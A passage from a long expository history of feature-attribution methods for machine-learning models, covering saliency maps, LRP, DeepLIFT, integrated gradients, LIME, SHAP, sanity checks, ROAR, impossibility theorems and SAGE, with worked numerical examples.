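The segmentation is there because the map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head.

Simonyan and colleagues' network, trained only on class labels, had an error of 46.4 per cent. The winner, a team from New York University, had an error of 29.9 per cent, but it had trained on photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. Simonyan and colleagues' group had also trained on boxes for its 2012 entry, which had an error of 50.0 per cent on the same dataset. They present the improvement as a success for a simple method, and it is an impressive result for a network not trained to find objects. However, ImageNet lists no other teams for the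 2013 task to compare it with.

The comparison with 2012 also combines two things. An answer counts only if both the class and the box are right, and the group's classifier had improved a great deal in between. Dividing the share of fully correct answers by the share of photographs with a correct class gives a rough idea of how well each system placed its boxes:

| System | Trained on boxes? | Classification error | Localisation error | Correct boxes, given a correct class |
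|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2012 | Yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| Oxford, 2013, saliency maps | No | 17.7% | 46.4% | 65% |
| New York University, 2013 | Yes | 15.7% | 29.9% | 83% |

The last column assumes that each team used the same class guesses in both tasks, which may not be exactly true. If it is roughly true, the saliency maps placed boxes slightly less well than the 2012 system, and the lower error came from better classification. Doing nearly as well without training on any boxes is still good evidence that the maps contain information about where objects are.

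The localisation test is weaker evidence that saliency maps explain predictions. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful explanation would highlight the water and do badly, while a map that always highlighted the boat would do well and hide the network's mistake. Landecker and colleagues had found cases like this among their images of chairs and Dalmatians. The segmentation also adds information, because it uses the photograph's colours to fill in the object. Many ImageNet photographs show one roughly central object that takes up much of the picture, so even a fixed box in the middle would sometimes be right. Simonyan and colleagues don't report how well such a box, or the segmentation without a saliency map, would have done.

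### How the gradient relates to deconvolution

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions were close to gradients. Going backwards through a convolution, both methods apply the same flipped filters. Going backwards through max pooling, both send the value to the position of the maximum. They differ only at rectified units:

- The gradient passes a value down if the unit was on when the network processed the image.
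- Deconvolution passes a value down if that value is itself positive.

In the example with two units, the values arriving from the score are 3 and 1. Deconvolution passes both down because they are positive, regardless of which unit was on, so the result is 3 × (1, −1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, −2) for both images. The gradient is (3, −3) for the image (2, 1) and (0, 1) for the image (1, 3). In a real network, the recorded pooling positions make deconvolution depend on the image, but this example has no pooling. Deconvolution also blocks negative values, so evidence against a feature is lost on the way down.

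Simonyan and colleagues call the gradient a generalisation of deconvolution because it works for units in any layer, including the class scores at the top. The two methods use different rules for rectified units, so "close relative" would be more accurate.

### How the gradient relates to the explanation vector

The paper mentions Baehrens and colleagues in one sentence, as having applied "a similar technique" in Bayesian classification. It cites no earlier work on sensitivity in neural networks, such as Zurada's, nor does it cite the 1995 paper that used the name "saliency map" for one map of a whole dataset.

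Explanation vectors and saliency maps both use the gradient of a model's output at one example, but saliency maps drop the gradient's signs. This matters less for photographs than for chemical compounds, because the sign in a photograph often depends on whether the object is darker or lighter than its background.

The other difference is in the output. Baehrens and colleagues used the probability of a class, and Simonyan and colleagues used its score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion, softmax, is

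P(c) = e^(score for c) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

and its slope for a pixel is

slope of P(c) = P(c) × (slope of the score for c − average slope of all the scores)

where the average weights each class by its probability. Suppose a network has only two classes, huskies and malamutes, and making one pixel slightly lighter raises both scores at a rate of 2. The slope of the probability is zero, since the pixel doesn't help to tell the breeds apart, but its saliency for "husky" is 2. The score can therefore highlight pixels that had no effect on the choice between classes. On the other hand, the slope of the probability nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain, as it did for the applicant far below the pass mark, and the slope of the score need not.

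### A picture of a whole class

The same paper has a method that explains no photograph at all. Simonyan and colleagues applied Erhan's idea to the class scores and looked for the image that maximises

score for class c − λ × (sum of squared pixel values)

where λ controls how strongly the search avoids extreme values. They started from a blank image, followed the gradient and added the average training photograph to the result. Erhan and colleagues had limited the image to a fixed size instead, and their networks had learned without labels, so nobody knew in advance what a unit stood for. With a labelled class, one knows which score to maximise.

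They say they chose the score because the search could raise a class's probability just by making the other classes less likely. When they tried maximizing the probability instead, the pictures were less clear. They give no separate reason for using the score in saliency maps.

For a linear model, the class image is w ÷ (2λ), the same weights that determine the saliency map. In a nonlinear network the two can differ. With λ = ½, the class image for the two-unit example is (3, −3), which turns on only the first unit. It doesn't show that an image such as (1, 3) can get its score from the second unit, through x₂ alone.

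## Replacing the plain gradient, 2014 to 2017

As min(x, 5) showed, a gradient can be zero even for a feature that determines the whole output. Researchers call this problem saturation. A network with one input and one rectified unit is enough to produce it:

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

At x = 2 the slope is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

Saturation also occurs in large networks. The Unofficial Google Data Science post describes a photograph of a fireboat, which Google's Inception network classified correctly with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel's value by its slope and adding up the products gave only 0.000046, so the gradient left nearly all of the score unexplained. The map highlighted pixels below a bridge with no obvious connection to the boat. When the researchers gradually brightened the photograph from black, the score had levelled off by the time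 the image reached about a fifth of its original brightness.

In 2014, before researchers tried to fix saturation, Springenberg and colleagues wanted clear pictures from networks without max pooling, for which deconvolution worked badly. Their method, guided backpropagation, passes a value down through a rectified unit only if the unit was on and the value is positive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that it therefore can't show which inputs counted against a class. It doesn't help with saturation either. In the small network, the value that reaches the rectified unit is −1, so guided backpropagation gives x a score of zero at every value, even at x = 0.5, where the plain gradient is 1.

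### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) raised a more general objection to gradients in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wrote that the slope at a point has no direct relation to the size of the output there. They wanted to find each pixel's share of the output, measured from the point of greatest uncertainty, where the output is zero. One of them, Klaus-Robert Müller, had earlier helped develop the gradient-based explanation vectors of 2010.

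Their method begins with the output, which it treats as the "relevance" of the top unit, and divides it among the units below, one layer at a time. The basic rule is

relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (xᵢ × wᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) × relevance of unit j

where xᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the units, and zⱼ is the sum of everything that enters unit j, including its bias (a constant that the network learns). A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from above. If there are no biases, the relevances in every layer add up to the output.

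In the small network at x = 2, the rectified unit is off, its weight to the output is −1, and the output's bias is 1:

relevance of the rectified unit = (0 × −1 ÷ 1) × 1 = 0

The bias absorbs all the relevance and none reaches x, so the basic rule doesn't fix saturation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, explains why. A rectified unit that is on has a slope of 1 and passes down all its relevance, while one that is off has a slope of 0 and passes down none. In a network of such units, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, list relevance propagation among the methods that deal with saturation, but the basic rule doesn't.

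Bach and colleagues also allow the user to assign the bias's share to the inputs. That would give x the missing 1, but x would get the same credit in a network whose output was always 1.

The basic rule is also unstable when the inputs to a unit nearly cancel. If they are 5 and −4.99, their sum is 0.01, so the first gets 500 times the unit's relevance and the second gets −499 times. Bach and colleagues suggest either adding a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance, or dividing relevance among the positive and negative inputs separately, with weights that the user chooses. These rules can produce different maps of the same prediction.

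The method keeps the signs that Simonyan and colleagues discarded. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues applied the same principle to a kernel classifier trained to detect polygons. Each training image had a single label, with no polygon locations marked. On a test image with both polygons and circles, pixels near polygons had positive relevance and pixels near circles had slightly negative relevance.

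### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replaced slopes with differences from a reference input. The user chooses the reference and runs the network on it, which gives a reference value for every unit. For a rectified unit, DeepLIFT's simpler rule is

multiplier = change in the unit's output ÷ change in the unit's input

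with both changes measured from the reference. The multipliers of successive layers combine in the same way as slopes do in backpropagation. A feature's contribution is its own change from the reference times its overall multiplier.

With a reference of x = 0, the rectified unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The weights before and after it are both −1:

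contribution of x = 2 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = 1

This recovers the missing 1. Using differences from a reference also avoids sudden jumps in an input's contribution. For a unit that computes max(0, x − 10), multiplying the gradient by the input gives x a contribution of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output has risen only to 0.01. DeepLIFT, with a reference of 0, gives x a contribution of 0.01 at x = 10.01.

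DeepLIFT's contributions always add up to the change in output:

sum of contributions = f(x) − f(reference)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this "summation-to-delta", and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "completeness". It is a useful check, since an explanation that accounts for 0.000046 of a score of 0.999961 fails it. But as Wang and colleagues point out, it is a single equation with one unknown per feature, so infinitely many attributions satisfy it.

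### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation depend on how a network computes its output. They give two networks that have the same output for every input:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At the input (3, 1) both return 1. With a reference of (0, 0), these are the attributions:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
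| DeepLIFT's simpler rule, first network | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT's simpler rule, second network | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Two banks with identical lending policies could therefore give the same applicant different explanations, only because their programmers had arranged the arithmetic differently. Plain gradients don't have this fault, since they depend only on the function. Integrated gradients keep that advantage but use the slopes along a whole path from a baseline to the input:

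integrated gradient of feature i = (xᵢ − baseline value of i) × average slope for i along the straight line from the baseline to x

As x goes from 0 to 2 in the small network, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, so x gets an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions add up to the change in output for any network whose output is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere.

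The researchers averaged the gradients of darker copies of the fireboat photograph. In the darkest copies, the important pixels were on the boat and its spout of water. As the image got brighter, the area around the boat became more prominent, but by then the gradients were tiny and added little to the average.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients were usually enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of its true value, though a translation network took up to 1,000. They also used the method to find a design flaw in a network that predicted the activity of drug molecules, after seeing that several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours.

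How often saturation matters depends on the data. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input, which suggested that few important units were saturated.

### The choice of baseline

Recovering the missing 1 required choosing a baseline, which the plain gradient doesn't need. With a baseline of 0, x contributes 1 to the small network's output. With a baseline of 0.5 it contributes 0.5, and with a baseline of 1 it contributes nothing.

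Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image. They admit that an image of random noise would also qualify, but note a visual advantage of black, which may give cleaner pictures of edges. But the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel always gets zero, even if it belongs to a black dog that the network has recognised. Shrikumar and colleagues used an empty background as the reference for handwritten digits, so an empty pixel gets no credit, although the gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8.

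For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence, as DeepLIFT's reference input. They advised users to choose a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

Even with the same baseline, methods can divide the total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line between them x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give x₁ the full 1 and x₂ nothing. The Shapley value gives each of them ½, because neither input can raise the output while the other stays at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues call the integrated gradients answer misleading, and they added a second rule to DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, which gives ½ each by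 treating positive and negative changes separately. The equal split seems better for someone who wants to know which inputs the output required, while the integrated gradients answer is more useful to someone who can make only a small change.

### LIME

All these methods need access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to explain any classifier from its outputs alone, in terms that people without training in machine learning could follow. They also thought that gradients were hard to interpret, particularly for confident predictions, where they are close to zero. Their method, LIME, works like this:

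1. Describe the example by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with some of the parts removed at random. In a photograph, a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−distance² ÷ σ²), so that copies similar to the original count most.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using no more than a fixed number of parts, such as ten. Its coefficients are the explanation.

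Explaining a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while one prediction by the Inception network took about ten minutes.

The width σ can greatly change the answer. The bank in the earlier example lends only to people with a sufficient income and no late payments. For an applicant who meets both conditions, removing a part means failing that condition, so there are four possible copies, and only the complete one gets a loan. If all four count equally, the linear model gives both conditions a coefficient of 0.5. If σ is so small that the copy failing both conditions hardly counts, both coefficients are close to 1.

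LIME also doesn't necessarily avoid saturation. If the copies of x = 2 in the small network differ from it only slightly, the output is 1 for all of them and LIME gives x a coefficient of zero, which is the objection Sundararajan and colleagues make. If removing x means setting it to 0, LIME gives x a coefficient of 1. So LIME has a baseline too, which is whatever replaces a missing part.

Ribeiro and colleagues made a strong practical case for looking at single predictions. Their classifier for distinguishing newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94 per cent of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of websites about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test, at 89 per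 cent, but reached 69 per cent on the websites. Choosing by test score alone would therefore have favoured the classifier that did worse on the websites.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether explanations help people notice such a fault. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

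They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs:

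| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and it is hard to see what besides the explanations would have made 13 more students think of the background. But there was no control group looking at the photographs again without explanations, and both mistakes already pointed to snow. The fault was also easy to show, because snow covers whole patches of a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made the classifier bad, which later accounts sometimes leave out. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that Ribeiro and colleagues "observed" the fault, and mention it alongside a real controversy over a criminal justice system.

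### SHAP

LIME's coefficients need not add up to the model's output. In the bank example with equal weights, the linear model predicts 0.75 for the approved applicant, whose real output is 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out to repair this. They noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and three earlier methods based on the Shapley value all produce explanations of the same form:

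explanation = base value + sum of the shares of the features that are present

They then proved that, once one has decided what it means for a feature to be missing, only the Shapley value meets these conditions:

- The base value and the shares add up to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets a share of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its share doesn't fall.

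Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. With M features, the weight of a copy in which s of them are present is

weight = (M − 1) ÷ [(number of ways to choose s features from M) × s × (M − s)]

The weight is infinite for the copy with every feature and the copy with none, so the linear model has to match the output exactly for both. For the bank, it must give 0 when both conditions fail and 1 when both hold. The two remaining copies, in which one condition holds, have equal weights and outputs of 0. The best fit is therefore ½ for each condition. (The earlier shares of 0.375 used the average applicant as the baseline, instead of one who fails both conditions.)

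As Sarpong and Commey stress, the proof does not specify how to calculate the output when a feature is missing. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the base value is typically either an average output or the output for a chosen reference input. Lundberg and Lee use the average, and define the output for a set of known features as the expected output given their values. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they usually approximate it by assuming that the features are independent.

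Lundberg and Lee credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. SHAP added the proof for this whole group of methods, an estimate that needed fewer runs of the model, faster versions for particular kinds of model, and public software. It also gave users of LIME and DeepLIFT, many of whom had no background in game theory, a reason to care about the Shapley value.

### What "feature importance" came to mean

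Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of two earlier general methods. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) compared fourteen methods, though some work only on neural networks. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a survey of ways to compute Shapley values, calls attributions for single predictions "extremely popular". Wang and colleagues found more than 200,000 results for "explainable AI" on Google Scholar and decided the subject was too large for one review, so they covered only gradient-based methods, which they divided into four groups.

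The search count includes every kind of explanation, so it doesn't measure how much of the growth came from per-example attribution. Vocabulary is better evidence of the shift. Wang and colleagues use "feature importance" as another name for feature attribution, which they classify as a way to explain a specific prediction. At least in their part of the field, a term that had usually meant a score for a whole dataset now meant a score for one example.

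Work on dataset-level importance continued, mainly with tabular data. In 2015, the year relevance propagation was published, Grömping reviewed importance measures for regression, and Fischer was still debating Garson's weights from 1991. Researchers who developed per-example methods also knew these methods had limits. In their post on integrated gradients, Google researchers acknowledged that the method doesn't directly explain the network as a whole.

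Ribeiro and colleagues tried to supply one by combining explanations. They gave each word a score for the whole dataset:

importance of a word = √(sum of the absolute values of its LIME coefficients over all the texts)

They used the scores to choose a few texts whose explanations together covered the most important words, so a person could judge the model without reading hundreds of explanations. They had no such score for photographs, where the same position can show different things from one image to the next, and left that problem for later work.

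## Tests of per-example attribution and the return to dataset-level importance, 2018 to 2026

By the end of 2017 there were many ways to explain a single prediction but few ways to check an explanation. People often judged a saliency map by whether it highlighted what they would have looked at themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this can be. An edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures much like some saliency maps without using a network or training data.

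### Randomising the network

If a map explains what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on trained networks, randomizing the weights layer by layer from the output down and recomputing the maps at each step. The maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, so they can't help anyone find a fault in a network's weights.

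Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one photograph, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had become random. But the signs had changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The cause is the multiplication by the input, as a row of four invented pixels shows:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
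|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Slope × brightness, trained network | 0 | 8 | −9 | 0 |
| Slope × brightness, random network | 0 | −8 | 9 | 0 |

Without the signs, both maps are 0, 8, 9, 0, which is just the picture itself.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

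A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for finding faults in a model. A method that passes may still be unsuitable, since random noise generated from the network's weights would also pass. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and passed. The test nevertheless remains in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to maps from a newer type of image classifier.

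### Removing the top-ranked pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels that a method ranks highest carry the most information. Their procedure, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), goes as follows:

1. Train a network and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
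3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Retraining is necessary because a network that has never seen images full of blank pixels may fail for that reason alone. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A retrained network reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed to classify the images remained.

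They also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, so that ranking seemed to work well. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels and mostly did worse. They didn't beat an edge detector either. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave rankings far better than random. Squaring a single map helped only slightly, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why combining squaring with averaging worked so well.

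ROAR scores per-example rankings by a dataset-level result, the accuracy of new networks over the whole test set. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as an indicator of the key features of the dataset, rather than of one trained model. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and every applicant's savings match their income exactly. A faithful explanation ranks income first, but a new model trained without income can predict just as well from savings, so the explanation gets no credit under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluated model isn't the original one and that redundant features can hide a good ranking. They removed different shares of the pixels partly for this reason.

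The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a digit, blanking them out leaves a gap in the shape of that digit, which a new network can learn to recognize. This may be one reason why some methods did worse than random.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR scores often improved when they altered finished maps without consulting the model or the data, even though such changes can't add any information about the model. Blurrier maps tended to do better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similarly found that smoothing its own maps raised them to the level of the best methods. The variants that did well in the original ROAR study tended to remove whole objects, so they may have benefited from this effect. ROAR results are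 good evidence that high-ranked pixels are often replaceable, but weaker evidence about which method describes a model best.

### The impossibility theorems

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee better predictions than guessing. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

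Two invented models with one feature show the problem:

first model: f = x

second model: f = 2x up to x = 2, and 6 − x after that

Both models return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 3 at x = 3, so any complete method gives the feature a contribution of 3 in both. But raising x slightly from 3 increases the first output and decreases the second. A rejected applicant who learns only that income contributed +3 can't tell whether more income would help. The slopes at x = 3 are 1 and −1, which distinguish the models, but only for small changes in x.

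Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build such pairs for any two kinds of behaviour near an example. The family of possible models must include simple functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do, and the baseline must reach outside the neighbourhood in question. Any yes-or-no test that uses only the attribution then satisfies

probability of a correct "yes" + probability of a correct "no" ≤ 1

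where each probability is for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP is useless for every model, only that a user who knows nothing more about the model has no guarantee.

The experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular and three image datasets to test whether attributions showed which direction to change a feature in and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

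Both tasks concern sensitivity, while SHAP and integrated gradients measure contributions, so some failure is unsurprising. But people confuse sensitivity with contribution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. This works if one knows a limit on how fast the output can change. If that limit is 1, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting, with five runs, an effect in which a 5 per cent change in one feature moves the output by more than 1 per cent. For ten pixels that change together, a similar chance of detection requires about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

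### Replies to the theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, and later papers have responded to it in different ways. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own impossibility result, that one score per feature fails even for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. It also criticises the 2022 paper for not suggesting a way forward, although that paper does propose running the model repeatedly.

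Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, tried to repair SHAP by removing its dependence on distant examples. Their method varies the features only in a small region around the example, and shares out the variance of the output by the Shapley rule. For a linear model with independent changes, the size of a feature's score is

squared coefficient × variance of the feature in the region

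The VARSHAP paper reports better results than SHAP and LIME on artificial and real data. But variance doesn't show whether the prediction rises or falls as a feature increases. Near x = 3, the two invented models have slopes of 1 and −1 and get the same VARSHAP score, so the applicant still doesn't know whether more income would help. The user also has to choose the size of the region, as with LIME.

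Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended the negative results in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. Complexity here is roughly how well the models in the set can fit random labels. If someone knows only that a model is smooth, learning that its slope at one point is 2 rules out some models, but the rest can still give almost any output a short distance away, so the explanation isn't informative. SHAP values aren't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth either.

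The same explanations become informative if the trees are shallow, or if the slopes and curvature of a smooth model are small. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues doubt that current per-example methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to explanation. Their standard is demanding because it concerns knowledge of the whole model, and a true slope can still help an applicant who is considering only a small change.

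### Averaging SHAP values

Many researchers wanted to know about the whole model anyway, and per-example methods gave them a new way to find out. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes combining explanations for all the examples in a dataset to show a model's overall structure. The simplest combination is

mean absolute SHAP value of a feature = average, over the dataset, of |its SHAP value for one example|

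Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, report that scientists often rank features by this average and discard those near the bottom. They prove that this isn't safe, because the average can be zero for a feature the model uses.

This can happen because the usual, interventional version of SHAP runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose a bank has three equally common kinds of applicant: personal customers of branch A, personal customers of branch B, and business customers of branch C. The model gives these scores:

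| | Branch A | Branch B | Branch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | −1 | 0 (never occurs) |
| Business | −5 (never occurs) | 5 (never occurs) | 0 |

Branch matters, since personal customers score 1 at A and −1 at B. For a personal customer of branch A, the average score is 0 at first. If we learn the branch first, the average becomes (2 × 1 − 5) ÷ 3 = −1, because two-thirds of applicants are personal customers. If we learn the customer type first, learning the branch then changes the average from 0 to 1. The two changes, −1 and 1, average to zero, so the SHAP value of branch is zero for this customer, as it is for every real applicant.

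Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling every column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled data include business customers of A and B, whose SHAP values for branch are −3 and 3, so the mean absolute value rises from 0 to 0.67. They prove that a small value after this step does justify discarding a feature from the model, though the feature may still matter in the world.

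### When a high average doesn't mean better predictions

The opposite mistake is to assume that a feature with a high average improves the predictions. Suppose repayment depends only on income, but a bank's model has also learned a meaningless pattern in the last digit of the account number:

outcome = income

score = income + last digit

Income is coded as 1 (high) or −1 (low), the last digit as 1 (odd) or −1 (even), and all four combinations are equally common. Every SHAP value is then 1 or −1, so both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, even though the digit only adds errors.

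Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a score that would reveal this. Their method, SAGE, starts from the predictive power of a set of features:

predictive power = error of the average prediction − error when the model has only these features

Missing features are averaged out. For the bank, the squared errors are:

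| Features available | Squared error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 1 |
| Last digit | 2 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

SAGE divides the total with the Shapley rule. Income adds 1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its SAGE value is 1. The last digit subtracts 1 in either position, so its value is −1. Permutation importance gives a third answer:

| | Income | Last digit |
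|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE value | 1 | −1 |

Shuffling the digit replaces one meaningless value with another, so the error stays at 1. SAGE compares the model with a version without the digit, so it shows that the digit does harm.

SAGE also averages per-example scores, but these divide up the reduction in error instead of the output. Calculating them therefore requires the true outcomes, while SHAP values require only the model and its inputs. The last digit gets 0 for applicants whose digit happens to agree with the outcome and −2 for the others, which averages to −1. Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE values by sampling, which is faster than explaining every example separately and shows how uncertain each estimate is.

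Even with SAGE, a hospital can't tell which tests to drop, because two identical tests get equal credit although the hospital could do without either one. Sarpong and Commey warn against treating any dataset-level Shapley score as a rule for selecting features, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. In its exact form, SAGE can also credit a feature that the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. In practice, Covert and colleagues fill in missing features independently, as interventional SHAP does, because this is easier.

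Correlation makes rankings unstable too. Two equally accurate models may rely on income and savings in opposite proportions, so a ranking faithful to each model has to change when the bank retrains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked formal proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under such conditions. The core argument is four lines long, and statisticians had long known about the problem in regression.

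### Finding shortcuts by clustering heatmaps

In work on brain scans, Rasmussen and colleagues grouped similar explanations instead of averaging over the whole dataset. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applied a similar idea to heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

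The method, SpRAy, computes a heatmap for every image of interest and shrinks it to a coarse grid. It then links similar heatmaps and looks for groups among them. A person inspects a few from each group to see what the classifier relies on. For example, if a classifier recognises some horses by a photographer's mark in the corner, those images can form their own group. In recordings of the video games Breakout and Video Pinball, SpRAy also separated phases of play that were harder to distinguish in the game images themselves.

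*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added scores for how well the groups separate, so people could inspect the most suspicious classes first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a test in which half the handwritten zeros were red and the rest white. The paper explains that single heatmaps can reveal a shortcut but can't show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts.

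Shrinking the heatmaps makes them easier to compare but doesn't align the photographs. Comparing them should make it easy to find a mark that always appears in the same corner, but a shortcut that can appear anywhere, such as a patch of grass, may be harder to find.

### Choosing a score for scientific work

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are statistics that summarise complicated functions and, like a mean or a correlation, are useful only if people know what question they answer. *φ-Table* (2025) makes the related complaint that researchers usually report a ranking of features by the average size of their SHAP values, without the direction of the effects or any measure of uncertainty or stability.

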